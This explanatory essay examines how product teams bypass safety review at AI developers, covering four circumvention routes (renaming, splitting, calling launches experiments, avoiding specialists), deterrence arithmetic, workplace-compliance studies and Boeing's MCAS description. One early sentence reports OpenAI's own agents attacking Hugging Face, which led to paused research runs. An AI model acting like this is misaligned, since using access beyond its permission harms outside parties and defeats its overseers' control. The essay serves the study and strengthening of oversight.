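# How product teams go around safety review, and how AI safety teams can find and deter it

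## What a review gate is and how work gets around it

A launch review is a company's check of a product, feature or model before people start to use it. Software companies check for security, privacy and legal compliance. Companies that build AI systems have added safety reviews, in which specialists assess what harm a system could do, how often it causes that harm in tests, and whether its safeguards work. A review is a review gate when it is compulsory and people outside the product team carry it out. The team may not launch, or take any other risky step the gate covers, until it passes the review.

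An unreviewed launch is any launch that met the criteria for review but did not get it, whatever the reason. Circumvention is the narrower case in which somebody knowingly arranged the work to avoid review. It does not require malice. A manager who relabels a product to save three weeks has circumvented the gate, even if they honestly believe the product is harmless.

### What reviewers do and what they can decide

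Reviews rely largely on documents that the product team writes. Before Microsoft's teams release a generative AI application, they submit their plan for managing its risks to specialists from across the company, who respond with recommendations and requirements, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The plan follows steps from a framework by the US standards institute NIST: map the risks (list what could go wrong), measure them (test how often it does) and manage them (add safeguards). Microsoft runs this review centrally, which it said in *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly* made weaknesses easier to find across its whole range of products, though this depends on teams submitting their products for review.

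A more demanding review called Sensitive Uses applies to systems whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Engineers, lawyers, social scientists and security specialists staff it.

Reviewers can approve a launch, attach conditions to it, or refuse it. Conditions can change how a product works. For example, the Sensitive Uses team set requirements for Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary section of a radiology report. The product team met them partly by keeping the feature off until a radiologist requests it, and by keeping every draft out of the patient's record until the radiologist has reviewed and approved it.

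Reviewers tend to refuse a deployment by asking for more work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, can recommend approving a deployment, evaluating the model further or strengthening its protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A request for more work amounts to a temporary refusal, because OpenAI's rule is that a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, can't be deployed until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. But the group only advises, and under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees those decisions.

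### Where a developer can place a gate

The earliest place for a review gate is the training run. Once a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level, at which it could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In August 2026, OpenAI also described stricter security standards for the environments where it trains and tests its models. It had paused some research runs after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it said that meeting the new standards involved "great cost and delays" to its research.

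The next stage is internal deployment, when a company uses its own AI system for real work. OpenAI introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation for its Astra model, testing whether it behaved as its developers intended, before staff could use it more broadly. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Charlotte Stix and colleagues (2025) propose more permanent oversight by a team that supervises internal deployment and a board above that team. The board could, for example, require background checks before employees get access.

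A developer can also put a gate in front of a limited test with outside users. Microsoft first gave its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 to a select group of customers, then widened the testing and opened a public preview in August 2026, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends e-mail and manages calendars, went through a Sensitive Uses review because it can act on a user's behalf. Microsoft then released it through an early programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

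Public release is the last and most familiar place to put a gate. Where the gate is determines how much can happen before a reviewer has to look. If the only gate is at public release, staff can use a model on the company's own code for months, and several thousand outside testers can use it too, without anyone breaking a rule. Gates at all four points close that gap, but teams then have to wait for review four times.

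### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint gate, the Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures date from 2021. Microsoft (2023) described it in a paper on its safety policies, written for the UK AI Safety Summit. If a model reaches one of the capability thresholds the two companies defined together, the board must review it before its first release or its "downstream deployment" (its use in a further product or service).

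The companies' teams prepare a detailed file for the board, drawing on Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience of building and deploying models. The file records how the teams mapped, measured and managed the risks, including through adversarial testing and, where appropriate, third-party evaluations. Part of the review is finding out what the new model can do. By late 2023, several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through the process.

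Microsoft then holds its own review of the product. A model inside a search engine or an office program has extra safeguards around it, which reviewers can't test until someone builds them. So a model faces two gates before it reaches users in a Microsoft product, one for the model and one for the product.

All this is Microsoft's own account, written for a government, of how the board was meant to work. The companies may not always have kept to it. A former OpenAI employee, Rosie Campbell, testified in court that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it, as the trade site Shopifreaks reported in *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Even as designed, the board depends on somebody noticing that a model has reached a threshold and on the teams writing the file.

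### Four ways around a gate

The examples and calculations from here on use an invented developer with invented figures. It makes 1,000 changes to its products a year. A change must go through full review if it reaches more than 10,000 users or gives a model a new ability to act, such as sending email or running code. Teams send 150 changes a year to review and declare the other 850 out of scope. A review takes 15 working days.

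Renaming means describing a launch as a kind of work that the rule does not cover. For example, a team might give the company's assistant a new power to send e-mail for customers but file the change as "maintenance of the mail connector".

Splitting means dividing one launch into parts that each fall below the threshold for review. For example, a team releases a feature intended for 36,000 users in four stages, a week apart, to 9,000 users each. No single release needs review, even though together they reach more than three times the threshold.

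A team can also avoid review by calling a launch an experiment. It turns a feature on for 50,000 people and argues that a test is not yet a change to the product, but the test has no end date and nobody turns it off.

A team can also avoid consulting the specialists who would recognise the problem. Suppose it builds a tool that lets a model query customers' databases. The tool gives the model a new power to act only if the model can change the data as well as read it, which a security engineer could check in ten minutes. The team suspects the engineer would say it can, so it asks nobody and ticks "no" for new powers on the review form.

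The routes differ in the evidence they leave. An auditor can compare a misleading name with what the software does, consider four releases together, or check whether a test has an end date. When a team has not asked, the only evidence may be a ticked box, so this route is the hardest of the four to tell from ignorance.

### Mistakes, exemptions and overrides

Ignorance of the rules is common enough to need separate treatment, because their boundaries are often unclear even to careful readers. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework requires for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said that the group had misread it and that the safety report published with the model had sought to clarify it (Fortune,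 2026). This dispute was about safeguards, but a dispute over whether a review was required would look much the same. Ambiguous wording makes bad faith hard to infer, but a clarification that a company issues along with the launch it permits is weak evidence of what the rule meant before the launch.

The law has similar gaps. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it remains an open question whether the EU's AI Act applies to internal deployment at all. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company handles risks under that act and a US law on frontier AI, covers models that the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally". A team that misjudges a boundary like this in good faith has launched without review, but it has not circumvented review.

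In a legitimate exemption, the launch never met the criteria for review. At the invented developer, a team can rightly say that a change for 300 users that gives the model no new powers needs no full review. The rule also allows a team to cut a planned launch from 12,000 users to 9,000 to stay under the threshold, if it means to leave it there. The team with four releases of 9,000, by contrast, always intended to reach all 36,000. People can also claim an exemption that nobody granted. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass a safety board.

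In an open override, someone with the authority to set the gate aside does so on the record. OpenAI's leaders, for example, have the authority to reject a recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group. Their decision may be bad, but it is clear who made it, and the board committee that oversees them can ask about it. An open override that skips the review altogether still produces an unreviewed launch, but it isn't circumvention because nothing is concealed. The person must have the authority and must act openly. A product director who lacks the authority cannot override a gate, and a chief executive who has it but misleads the reviewers has not overridden the gate openly.

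Months later, an investigator who finds a launch with no review on file may not immediately know which of these happened, because the file is missing in every case. She has to establish whether the work met the criteria, what the team knew at the time, and whether anyone with the authority to decide had done so.

### The scope decision

Before any review begins, someone has to make the scope decision, which is whether the work requires review. If the team whose work would be reviewed makes this decision, it is a self-classification.

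Companies rely on self-classification because of the volume of cases. Microsoft's teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert guidance in 2024, and nearly 2,500 in the twelve months to June 2026. To handle this volume, Microsoft has employees answer a small set of fact-based questions about their technology, and software then routes them to the requirements that apply. The company added quality controls at the same time to strengthen confidence that the assessments fit the releases. These measures are sensible, but both totals leave out any launch that nobody submitted.

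Answers to some review questions are easier to check than others. Anyone can later check the answer to "Will this reach more than 10,000 users?" against usage logs. But "Could foreseeable misuse cause significant psychological injury?" requires judgement, and two honest people may answer it differently. Microsoft added a second reader for one set of hard questions. It reported that when it screened its systems for practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits, engineering teams filled in a questionnaire, and experts read the answers and went back to the teams where something needed clarifying. This takes up specialists' time, and it is better at catching poor judgement than false descriptions, because the experts start from what the team wrote.

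The scope decision is the weak point of a gate because reviewers examine only what teams declare to them, and the people who declare it also bear the time, effort, delay and risk of refusal that come with a review. At the invented developer, a team that answers "in scope" loses three weeks and possibly the launch, but it loses nothing immediately if it answers "out of scope".

A review department that learns only from the cases it receives will also learn much more about excessive caution than about too little caution. When a team submits a harmless change, reviewers notice the mistake at once because it wastes their time, and they may well ask for narrower criteria. But reviewers won't find out that a team failed to submit a dangerous change unless it causes trouble after launch.

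The developer's teams have declared 850 changes out of scope on their own word. If one in fifty of those met the criteria for review, 17 changes a year launch unreviewed. If one in ten did, 85 launch unreviewed, and only 150 of the 235 changes that needed review get it, or 64 per cent, assuming that every change sent to the gate belonged there. Better reviewers or more thorough tests would not reduce the 17 or the 85. The developer cannot tell from its own records which case it is in, because both would show 150 changes reviewed and 850 declared out of scope.

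## Finding out why teams avoid review, and whether strictness is the cause

A developer that finds teams launching without safety review can make the review lighter or enforce it more strictly. Which of these will work depends on why teams avoid it. If they avoid it because it is slow, a faster review should bring some of them back. But if an executive would have skipped any review, a lighter one only reduces the scrutiny of launches that would have been reviewed anyway.

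A safety review can also be strict in several ways. It may take a long time, refuse many launches, demand a lot of evidence or cover many kinds of work. These don't have to go together. One company's reviewers might hold launches to a high standard and still answer within three days, while another's might take a month and approve nearly everything.

### The team's choice as a calculation

Suppose that a team cares only about its own costs. Going through review costs it the delay, plus the chance of refusal multiplied by the value it would lose. Avoiding review costs it the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, where the penalty covers everything a caught team loses, including time spent in the review it skipped. Write D for the cost of the delay, r for the chance of refusal, V for the value of the launch, p for the chance of detection and F for the penalty. The team does better by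 going through review when

p × F > D + r × V

so the penalty has to exceed (D + r × V) ÷ p before it deters anyone.

At the invented developer, each working day of delay costs a team $20,000. Leaving refusal aside, the 15-day review costs $300,000.

| Length of review | Cost of the delay | Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | $300,000 | 5% | $6 million |
| 15 days | $300,000 | 30% | $1 million |
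| 3 days | $60,000 | 30% | $200,000 |

A company can withhold a bonus, block a promotion, undo a launch or dismiss somebody, but it's hard to see how it could cost a product team $6 million. The team may not feel the full $300,000 cost of the delay, since the company bears much of it. But at 5 per cent detection, the penalty must still be 20 times whatever the review costs the team, so even if its members feel only $30,000 of the delay, the penalty must cost them $600,000.

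Reversing the calculation gives the detection rate a company needs to deter teams from avoiding review. If its heaviest realistic penalty is equivalent to a $500,000 loss for a team that bears the full cost of the delay, the company has to catch 60 per cent of avoiders when review takes 15 days, but only 12 per cent when it takes three.

Faster review is less likely to bring back teams that fear refusal. A team with a launch worth $4 million and a 10 per cent chance of refusal has an expected loss from refusal of $400,000, however long the review takes. Including delay, a 15-day review costs this team $700,000 and a three-day review costs it $460,000, a cut of 34 per cent. For a team with no fear of refusal, the shorter wait cuts the cost by 80 per cent. Faster review would therefore tend to recover harmless launches first, and teams might still avoid review for the launches that reviewers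 most need to see.

A company has much control over its chance of detecting misconduct, and it may not want that chance to be high. *Performance Pay, Internal Control, and Employee Misconduct* (Kräkel and Schöttner, 2025) models a firm with an employee who can raise results by working harder or by manipulation. Manipulation harms people outside the firm, but shareholders may gain from it as long as nobody detects it. In the model, a profit-maximising firm uses internal control mainly to make performance pay work better, which can either reduce or increase manipulation. The result is theoretical and doesn't show how many firms behave this way, but it is a reason to ask whether low detection at a real company is an oversight or a choice.

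The calculation omits loyalty, habit and belief in the purpose of the review. An engineer may submit a change because she thinks the reviewers catch real faults, or because she has always submitted such changes. Colleagues can also discourage her from submitting it. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, 2016), a doctoral thesis on security in two large companies, cites a classification that includes two social risks of following rules. Colleagues may lose trust in a person who won't bend a rule to help them, and they may think her paranoid or a poor team player. An engineer who insists on review when the rest of her team wants to ship would probably face both risks.

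### The compliance budget

The calculation also treats each review as a separate decision, although a team may have five other forms to fill in that week. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) proposed a way to think about the combined burden of such demands. They interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not follow security policies. The main factors were the drawbacks and benefits that employees experienced or expected for themselves, and those they perceived for the organisation.

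From this they developed the idea of a compliance budget. Employees have a limited willingness to put time and effort into following rules, and each new demand uses some of it up. Kirlappos adds that the budget may shrink when people have to deliver quickly. *Confident yet Concerned* (2026), a study of computing students' attitudes to security, describes the theory as saying that employees who reach their limit may refuse to comply or look for a way around the rules.

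For example, a team at the invented developer receives a ten-minute safety form just after finishing a privacy questionnaire, a licence check and an accessibility audit. The simple calculation implies that the team will fill in the form properly, because the form on its own takes little effort. But if the team has used up its compliance budget, someone may tick whichever boxes finish the form soonest. Safety reviewers who studied only their own form would find nothing wrong with it. A developer could check which account fits better by comparing the accuracy of safety forms from teams with one compliance task that month and teams with six.

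Beautement and colleagues recommend that managers treat the budget like a financial one. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, list the 2008 paper's four ways to influence it: design, culture, monitoring and sanctions. Three of these correspond to terms in the calculation, since better design reduces the burden of review, monitoring raises the chance of detection, and sanctions are the penalty. Culture affects the motives that the calculation leaves out.

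Seventeen interviews can show that some employees reason this way, but not how big anyone's budget is or whether irritation with one department's rules carries over to another's.

### Employees who work around security rules

A larger set of interviews gives more detail about what happens when rules get in the way of work. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews with employees of one multinational in the United States and Britain. The company invited all staff by e-mail newsletter, and its chief information security officer encouraged them to take part and assured them that nobody would identify them or follow up on what they said. The researchers scheduled the first 120 people who responded, spoke to each for about 50 minutes and paid them the equivalent of $40. They asked what people knew about a set of company security policies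 and how they had experienced them, and didn't press for confessions.

The study used three causes of non-compliance:

- Some employees were unaware of the risk or of the policy.
- Some knew the rule but found it too costly to follow.
- Some found it impossible to comply. At this company, for instance, the official encrypted USB drives were too small for some of the files that people needed to move.

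These categories came from Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse's first analysis of the same interviews, published a year earlier, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

Of the 118 employees, 47 described times when following the rules slowed their main work. Fifty-three said security mechanisms had blocked that work, and 43 said they had resorted to unapproved practices in response. Thirty-eight blamed slow IT support for having to find their own solutions. One described a colleague who used other people's logins while he waited about four months for access to the team's systems. By the end of the wait, he was about to leave. Another employee had learned to ask senders to change a file's extension so that it would get past the company's filter.

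Many of these people were still trying to protect the company. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took steps to protect it. For example, some who used unencrypted USB sticks deleted the files afterwards. This was sensible but inadequate, because other people can recover deleted files. The researchers call such home-made measures shadow security, after shadow IT, the technology that staff use without the IT department's approval.

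A product team could do something similar by skipping the official safety review and spending a weekend trying to make its own model misbehave. The calculation doesn't account for a team that believes in the purpose of the review but still avoids it. A lecture on the importance of safety would probably not change the team's behaviour, since it already agrees.

Local managers played a large part in this. Fifty-seven participants said they worked out what security required by talking with their manager or colleagues, yet the three managers in the study said they had received no security training. Eight participants felt the company ignored the concerns they raised. In a launch process, the equivalent would be a team lead who makes scope decisions by custom and has stopped reporting problems with the review form.

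The numbers have several limitations. The participants volunteered for interviews about security, so they may have had stronger views on it, or more complaints, than their colleagues. They all worked for one firm. The interviewers didn't ask directly about infractions, so more than 43 participants may have used unapproved practices. People explaining why they broke a rule also have a reason to blame the rule.

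The bigger difficulty is that these were security rules, not launch reviews. Someone can copy a file to the wrong USB stick without anyone else's agreement, and it saves them a few minutes. Keeping a product launch away from reviewers can require several people to cooperate for weeks, and the public then sees the product. The higher stakes could make teams more cautious about avoiding review or give them more reason to try.

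In a survey at the same company, Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse collected 1,256 responses to a set of scenarios. In one scenario, a group needed to share a large set of files before a deadline, but some members lacked permission to open them, and correcting the permissions would take about a week. The most popular solution, which 32.6 per cent chose, was to e-mail the restricted files to the whole group. The people who chose it rated its severity as a breach at four out of five, so they knew it was risky. In their comments, most respondents treated the consequences of missing the deadline as certain and severe, and the security risk as only a possibility.

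Kirlappos gives a higher figure for what appears to be the same scenario, 47 per cent of the 877 people who answered it. The survey can't show how many employees would have waited for permission, because all four answers it offered involved breaking the rules.

A second company provides something closer to a comparison, because the same workforce, under the same management, followed the rules that were easy to follow and worked around the difficult ones. In 82 interviews there, 43 people told Kirlappos that quick set-up of access reduced the need to share passwords, and 29 said the same of easy password resets. But team access to the official file-sharing systems was troublesome to set up, and 64 people shared files by e-mail or through outside services such as Dropbox instead.

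This is evidence against the view that some people simply break rules, and the best support in these interviews for blaming the burden of compliance. But it depends on employees' accounts of their own motives, and sharing a password differs from sharing a file in ways other than how long the official process takes.

### Researchers who deceive ethics boards

Ethics review of research on people resembles launch review more closely than a password rule does. A researcher describes planned work to outsiders, who rely on that description being honest and can demand changes or reject the work. In the United States, these outsiders are institutional review boards. Keith-Spiegel and Koocher (2005) argue in *The IRB paradox* that some boards encourage the deceit they exist to prevent. Researchers who believe a board has treated them unjustly may deceive it, and the board will rarely find out.

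In the interview *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006), Koocher described the evidence he and Keith-Spiegel had gathered. They mailed more than 1,000 anonymous questionnaires to psychologists and to scientists with US federal funding. He estimated that 400 to 600 people replied, and some telephoned with their stories. The published accounts, which the pair adapted, include researchers who overwhelmed a review board with boring detail while leaving out the controversial parts of a study. One researcher routinely began collecting data before approval because she thought the reviews took too long. Another failed to win approval after two appeals, then submitted a paper with invented data and claimed to have followed the board's requirements.

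A product team could do the first two by mentioning a new capability on page 40 of its review file, or by turning on a feature while the review is pending. The stories give examples of avoidance, but we can't infer from them how common it is, because people with a grievance had more reason to call. Koocher also mentioned a motive unrelated to the board's behaviour. An administrator had told him that she sympathised with researchers who run large laboratories and may have to lay off staff if their funding lapses. Those researchers would be under pressure even if the board treated them fairly.

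Keith-Spiegel and Koocher planned an experiment to isolate the effect of unfairness. According to their project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, they would show people a short story about a researcher's misconduct that portrayed the review board's action as either just or unjust. They expected readers of the unjust version to rate the misconduct as less serious and to sympathise more with the offender. If the versions differ only in the board's behaviour, that behaviour must cause any difference in the ratings. However, people may excuse in someone else what they wouldn't do themselves, so the experiment would measure tolerance of deceit rather than deceit itself.

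The work on ethics boards adds a factor that the calculation lacks, the feeling of unfair treatment, and strictness only partly explains that feeling. Keith-Spiegel and Koocher do blame "excessive protective zeal". But when Koocher listed what makes most researchers angry, he named delay, unresponsiveness, ambiguous feedback and objections without a clear basis, all of which a board can avoid without lowering its standards. *The Ethics Police?* cites earlier research which found that researchers tend to care more about whether a board treats them fairly than about whether it protects research subjects. If product teams are similar, a refusal with clear reasons may encourage avoidance less than an approval that arrives after weeks of contradictory questions.

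### Hidden research projects

Research on hidden projects inside companies complicates the idea that fewer rules mean less avoidance. Employees in research and development sometimes work on ideas that have no formal support, often without telling senior managers, hoping to benefit the company later. Management researchers call this bootlegging. Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal (2014), in *Going underground*, describe it as an attempt to gain autonomy and escape the constraints of accountability. They suggest that when a company severely restricts work outside its official projects, people may do some of that work in secret. On this account, strictness leads people to hide their work, as it seemed to at the multinational.

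In *Do formal management practices impact the emergence of bootlegging behavior?*, however, Globocnik and Salomo (2014) found that employees with more freedom over the direction of their work did more bootlegging, meaning work on hidden projects. So did employees who were rewarded for successful innovation. The study surveyed employees and used a statistical model to estimate how several management practices related to bootlegging. If a lack of freedom were the main cause, employees with more freedom should have done less of it.

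They found that formal procedures in the early stages of innovation both encouraged and discouraged hidden work. Where procedures were more formal, employees were more confident in their ability to develop new ideas, and confident employees did more bootlegging. But formality also made people less likely to ignore official structures when they promoted an idea or gathered resources for it.

A later company-level study, *Organizational antecedents to bootlegging* (Globocnik, Peña Häufler and Salomo, 2022), found a broadly similar pattern in responses from 930 people in 124 firms. Management practices that supported ideas from below were associated with a greater tendency to bootleg, while practices that set a particular direction for innovation had a weaker effect. The proposed explanation is strain: when the company encourages people to start things, more of the resulting work takes place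 outside the formal process.

An AI developer could create the same strain without changing its review. Suppose it doubles the number of launches it expects from each team, pays bonuses for them and keeps the same number of reviewers. Teams would have more reason to avoid review, even though the rules were no stricter. Queues would also lengthen, and someone who looked only at the queues might blame the reviewers.

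The comparison with launches is loose, because a hidden prototype usually harms nobody and its makers intend to show it to management eventually. The surveys also don't establish causation. Firms that give people freedom may attract employees who would start unofficial projects anywhere, and individual differences do seem to matter. *Individual and Contextual Factors Affecting Employees' Inclination to Bootlegging* (Globocnik, 2022) reviews studies that link bootlegging to people's appetite for risk as well as to formal and social control. Even so, the findings make it unsafe to assume that a lighter process alone will reduce hidden work.

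### Telling strictness apart from other causes

Deadlines are the hardest alternative explanation to separate from slow review, because the cost of a review's delay is its length multiplied by the cost of each day, and a deadline raises the daily cost. Suppose a day's delay normally costs a team $20,000 but costs $100,000 just before a trade fair. A 15-day review then costs $1.5 million, and even a three-day review costs $300,000, as much as a 15-day review in an ordinary month. Because the two factors multiply, it makes little sense to ask which one caused the avoidance. Moving the deadline might have prevented it, and so might speeding up the review.

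A team that doesn't know a change needs review, because the scope is unclear or it hasn't heard of the rule, can't be skipping review to avoid the burden. Confused teams should make mistakes in both directions, submitting some changes that don't need review and failing to submit some that do. If nearly all the mistakes save the team time, confusion is a poor explanation for them. Some teams don't ask whether a change needs review because they suspect it does. They are an intermediate case, since a slow review gives them more reason not to find out.

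Making review easier might not stop executives who would skip any review. According to Mira Murati's testimony, the false legal clearance came from OpenAI's chief executive, and a quicker form for product teams would not obviously have prevented it. Lower in the hierarchy, Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse found that companies often encouraged rule-breaking by rewarding productivity and rarely imposing the sanctions they threatened. One of the three researchers had studied a firm that publicly threatened instant dismissal for breaches of its main security rules. To carry out the threat, the firm would have had to dismiss half its workforce every month.

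The causes should leave different patterns in a company's records.

| Main cause | If review falls from 15 days to 3 | Where unreviewed launches would be most common |
|---|---|---|
| Slow review | Avoidance falls | Launches for which a day's delay costs most |
| Deadlines | Avoidance falls mainly for launches with fixed dates | The weeks before those dates |
| Unfair treatment | Little change if reviewers remain arbitrary | Teams that have had a disputed review |
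| Unclear scope | Little change | Borderline cases, with mistakes in both directions |
| Ignorance | Little change | New staff and teams that have never used the gate |
| Executives | Little change | Under the same executives, even after they change jobs |

Comparing avoidance in the year before and the year after a company speeds up its review would not separate these causes well. The company will probably also announce the change, retrain its staff and rewrite the form, so avoidance might fall because people had learned about the rule.

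Random assignment would be better. The invented developer could move a random half of its teams to the front of the review queue, so that they wait three days, while the others still wait 15. Both groups would have the same reviewers, criteria and penalties. After a year, specialists who don't know which group each team was in would check the changes the teams had declared out of scope. If avoidance was equally common in both groups, the length of the wait was probably not the main cause. The developer could also give a random half of each group a specialist who answers scope questions within an hour. That would show how much avoidance comes from confusion or ignorance, and whether quick advice helps more when review is slow.

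Such an experiment might miss a difference between the groups if wrong declarations are rare. Teams declare 850 changes out of scope each year, or about 425 in each group. If 10 per cent of the slow group's declarations were wrong and 5 per cent of the fast group's, the specialists would find about 42 wrong declarations in the slow group and 21 in the fast group, a difference that would seldom arise by chance. If the rates were 2 per cent and 1 per cent, they would find eight or nine in the slow group and about four in the fast group, which could easily happen by chance. The developer would then have to run the experiment for several years or pool its results with other companies.

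It also could not randomly assign chief executives. It could instead compare how the same executive treated different gates, and see whether one who skipped a three-week review also skipped checks that took an hour.

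## Launches renamed as something that needs no review

Renaming a launch is easy for a team, because many review rules depend on what the launch is called. The team can call a new function a modification of an old one, or a covered model an exempt one, without changing any code or making users wait.

Most software extends something older, so a team can often describe its launch truthfully in a way that puts it outside the review rule. This makes renaming hard to prove afterwards. An investigator has to show that the team chose the wording for its effect on the review, and people seldom write that down, although people at Boeing did.

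### How Boeing described MCAS

In 2011 Boeing began developing the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Boeing mounted larger engines further forward and higher than on the previous 737, which made the nose pitch up in some manoeuvres. To correct this, it added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot.

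Two separate groups at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX. One decided whether it was airworthy, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need. Boeing wanted no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot can finish on a tablet in hours, while Level D generally requires a full flight simulator. Boeing's own estimate of the cost of simulator training was $243.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's 2021 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the company.

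In 2013, Boeing staff proposed looking into dropping the name MCAS and treating the software as "revised speed trim". Speed Trim was an existing system that also moved the stabiliser. Presenting MCAS as new would have meant changing manuals and training, and staff noted in the company's tracking database on 21 May that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reproduces their comments.

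An e-mail of 7 June summarised the discussion. If Boeing emphasised that MCAS was a new function, an employee wrote, "there may be greater certification and training impact". The staff therefore planned to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. They also agreed to make their presentation to the European regulator consistent with the external description.

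They then asked an Authorized Representative whether the plan was acceptable, and the representative agreed to it. Authorized Representatives are Boeing employees whom the FAA authorises to do certification work on its behalf, and they are supposed to put the interests of the FAA and the public before the company's.

Boeing disputes that it hid anything. In a September 2020 letter to the committee, it wrote that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had called it "new", and that the 2013 team had decided to keep the name. The committee accepted that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, some of which described it as new, but replied that the letter left out the other part of the plan, which was how to describe MCAS externally.

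The committee also accepted that MCAS is technically part of the speed trim system, so an engineer who had never seen the e-mail could have described it that way in good faith. The e-mail is the evidence against the people who planned that description, because it records their reason, which was to avoid extra certification and training work.

Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason to be careful with its conclusions, but a weaker reason to doubt the e-mail and the database entry, which are Boeing's own records.

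### What regulators and pilots did not learn

The committee quotes a 2019 review by a panel of international aviation authorities, which found that FAA technical staff would not have learned key details of MCAS, including its inputs and the limits on what it could do, from Boeing's certification documents. Information had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. The certification produced 88 "issue papers" on particular features of the aircraft, but none was specifically about MCAS. The panel believed that fully informed staff would probably have required one, and that such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

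This judgement is made with hindsight, and the description was only one obstacle. By November 2016, the FAA had also delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

Boeing also changed the software after deciding how to describe it. As first designed, MCAS worked only in a sharp, high-speed turn outside normal airline flying, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a version that could move it by 2.5 degrees. This version also lowered the minimum speed for MCAS from about Mach 0.6 to about Mach 0.2, so it could act at nearly any speed the aircraft flew.

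About three hours after that approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official didn't know about the redesign and agreed. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

As a result, pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. Boeing also never told the FAA or the pilots about a 2012 simulator test. In that test, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic".

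In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft. Both crashed, and 346 people on board died. The Indonesian investigation into the first crash noted that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim, although MCAS moves the stabiliser faster.

Boeing's engineers had let MCAS rely on one sensor at a time and activate repeatedly, so the wording didn't cause the crashes by itself. But the wording made people outside Boeing less likely to ask, as an Authorized Representative had in 2015, whether a single faulty sensor would be a problem.

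### What Boeing admitted

In the 2021 agreement, Boeing accepted responsibility for a conspiracy to defraud the United States and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS. In November 2016, one of the pilots found in a simulator that MCAS now worked at low speeds, which was not what Boeing had told the group. He wrote to the other that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The other replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them about the change.

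Until then, both men could claim an honest mistake. After that, according to the agreed facts, they knew that the group misunderstood MCAS and had based its provisional training decision partly on that misunderstanding.

Boeing admitted to a conspiracy that began about that month, more than three years after the plan to describe MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, so the admission doesn't settle whether the plan was dishonest. The Department of Justice concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. It also noted that other Boeing employees had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the wider speed range. The group that decided on training never received that correction. An AI developer could make the same error by telling its privacy reviewers, but not its safety reviewers, that a feature has grown.

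### The exemption at OpenAI

A launch can also escape review without being renamed if somebody declares it exempt. The best-documented example at an AI company comes from Mira Murati, who testified that Sam Altman wrongly told her the legal department had exempted a model from review by OpenAI's safety board. The court saw her video deposition in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

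According to TechYes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026), Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. The article is a copy of a report by The Verge, which identifies the model only as one of OpenAI's GPT models. Murati testified that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). She sent the model to the board.

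Murati's account has some earlier support in memos that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to fellow board members in 2023. He wrote that when Murati asked Kwon, the general counsel, Kwon replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression", according to Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation. The memos describe Murati's own exchange with Kwon, so they don't add a second witness.

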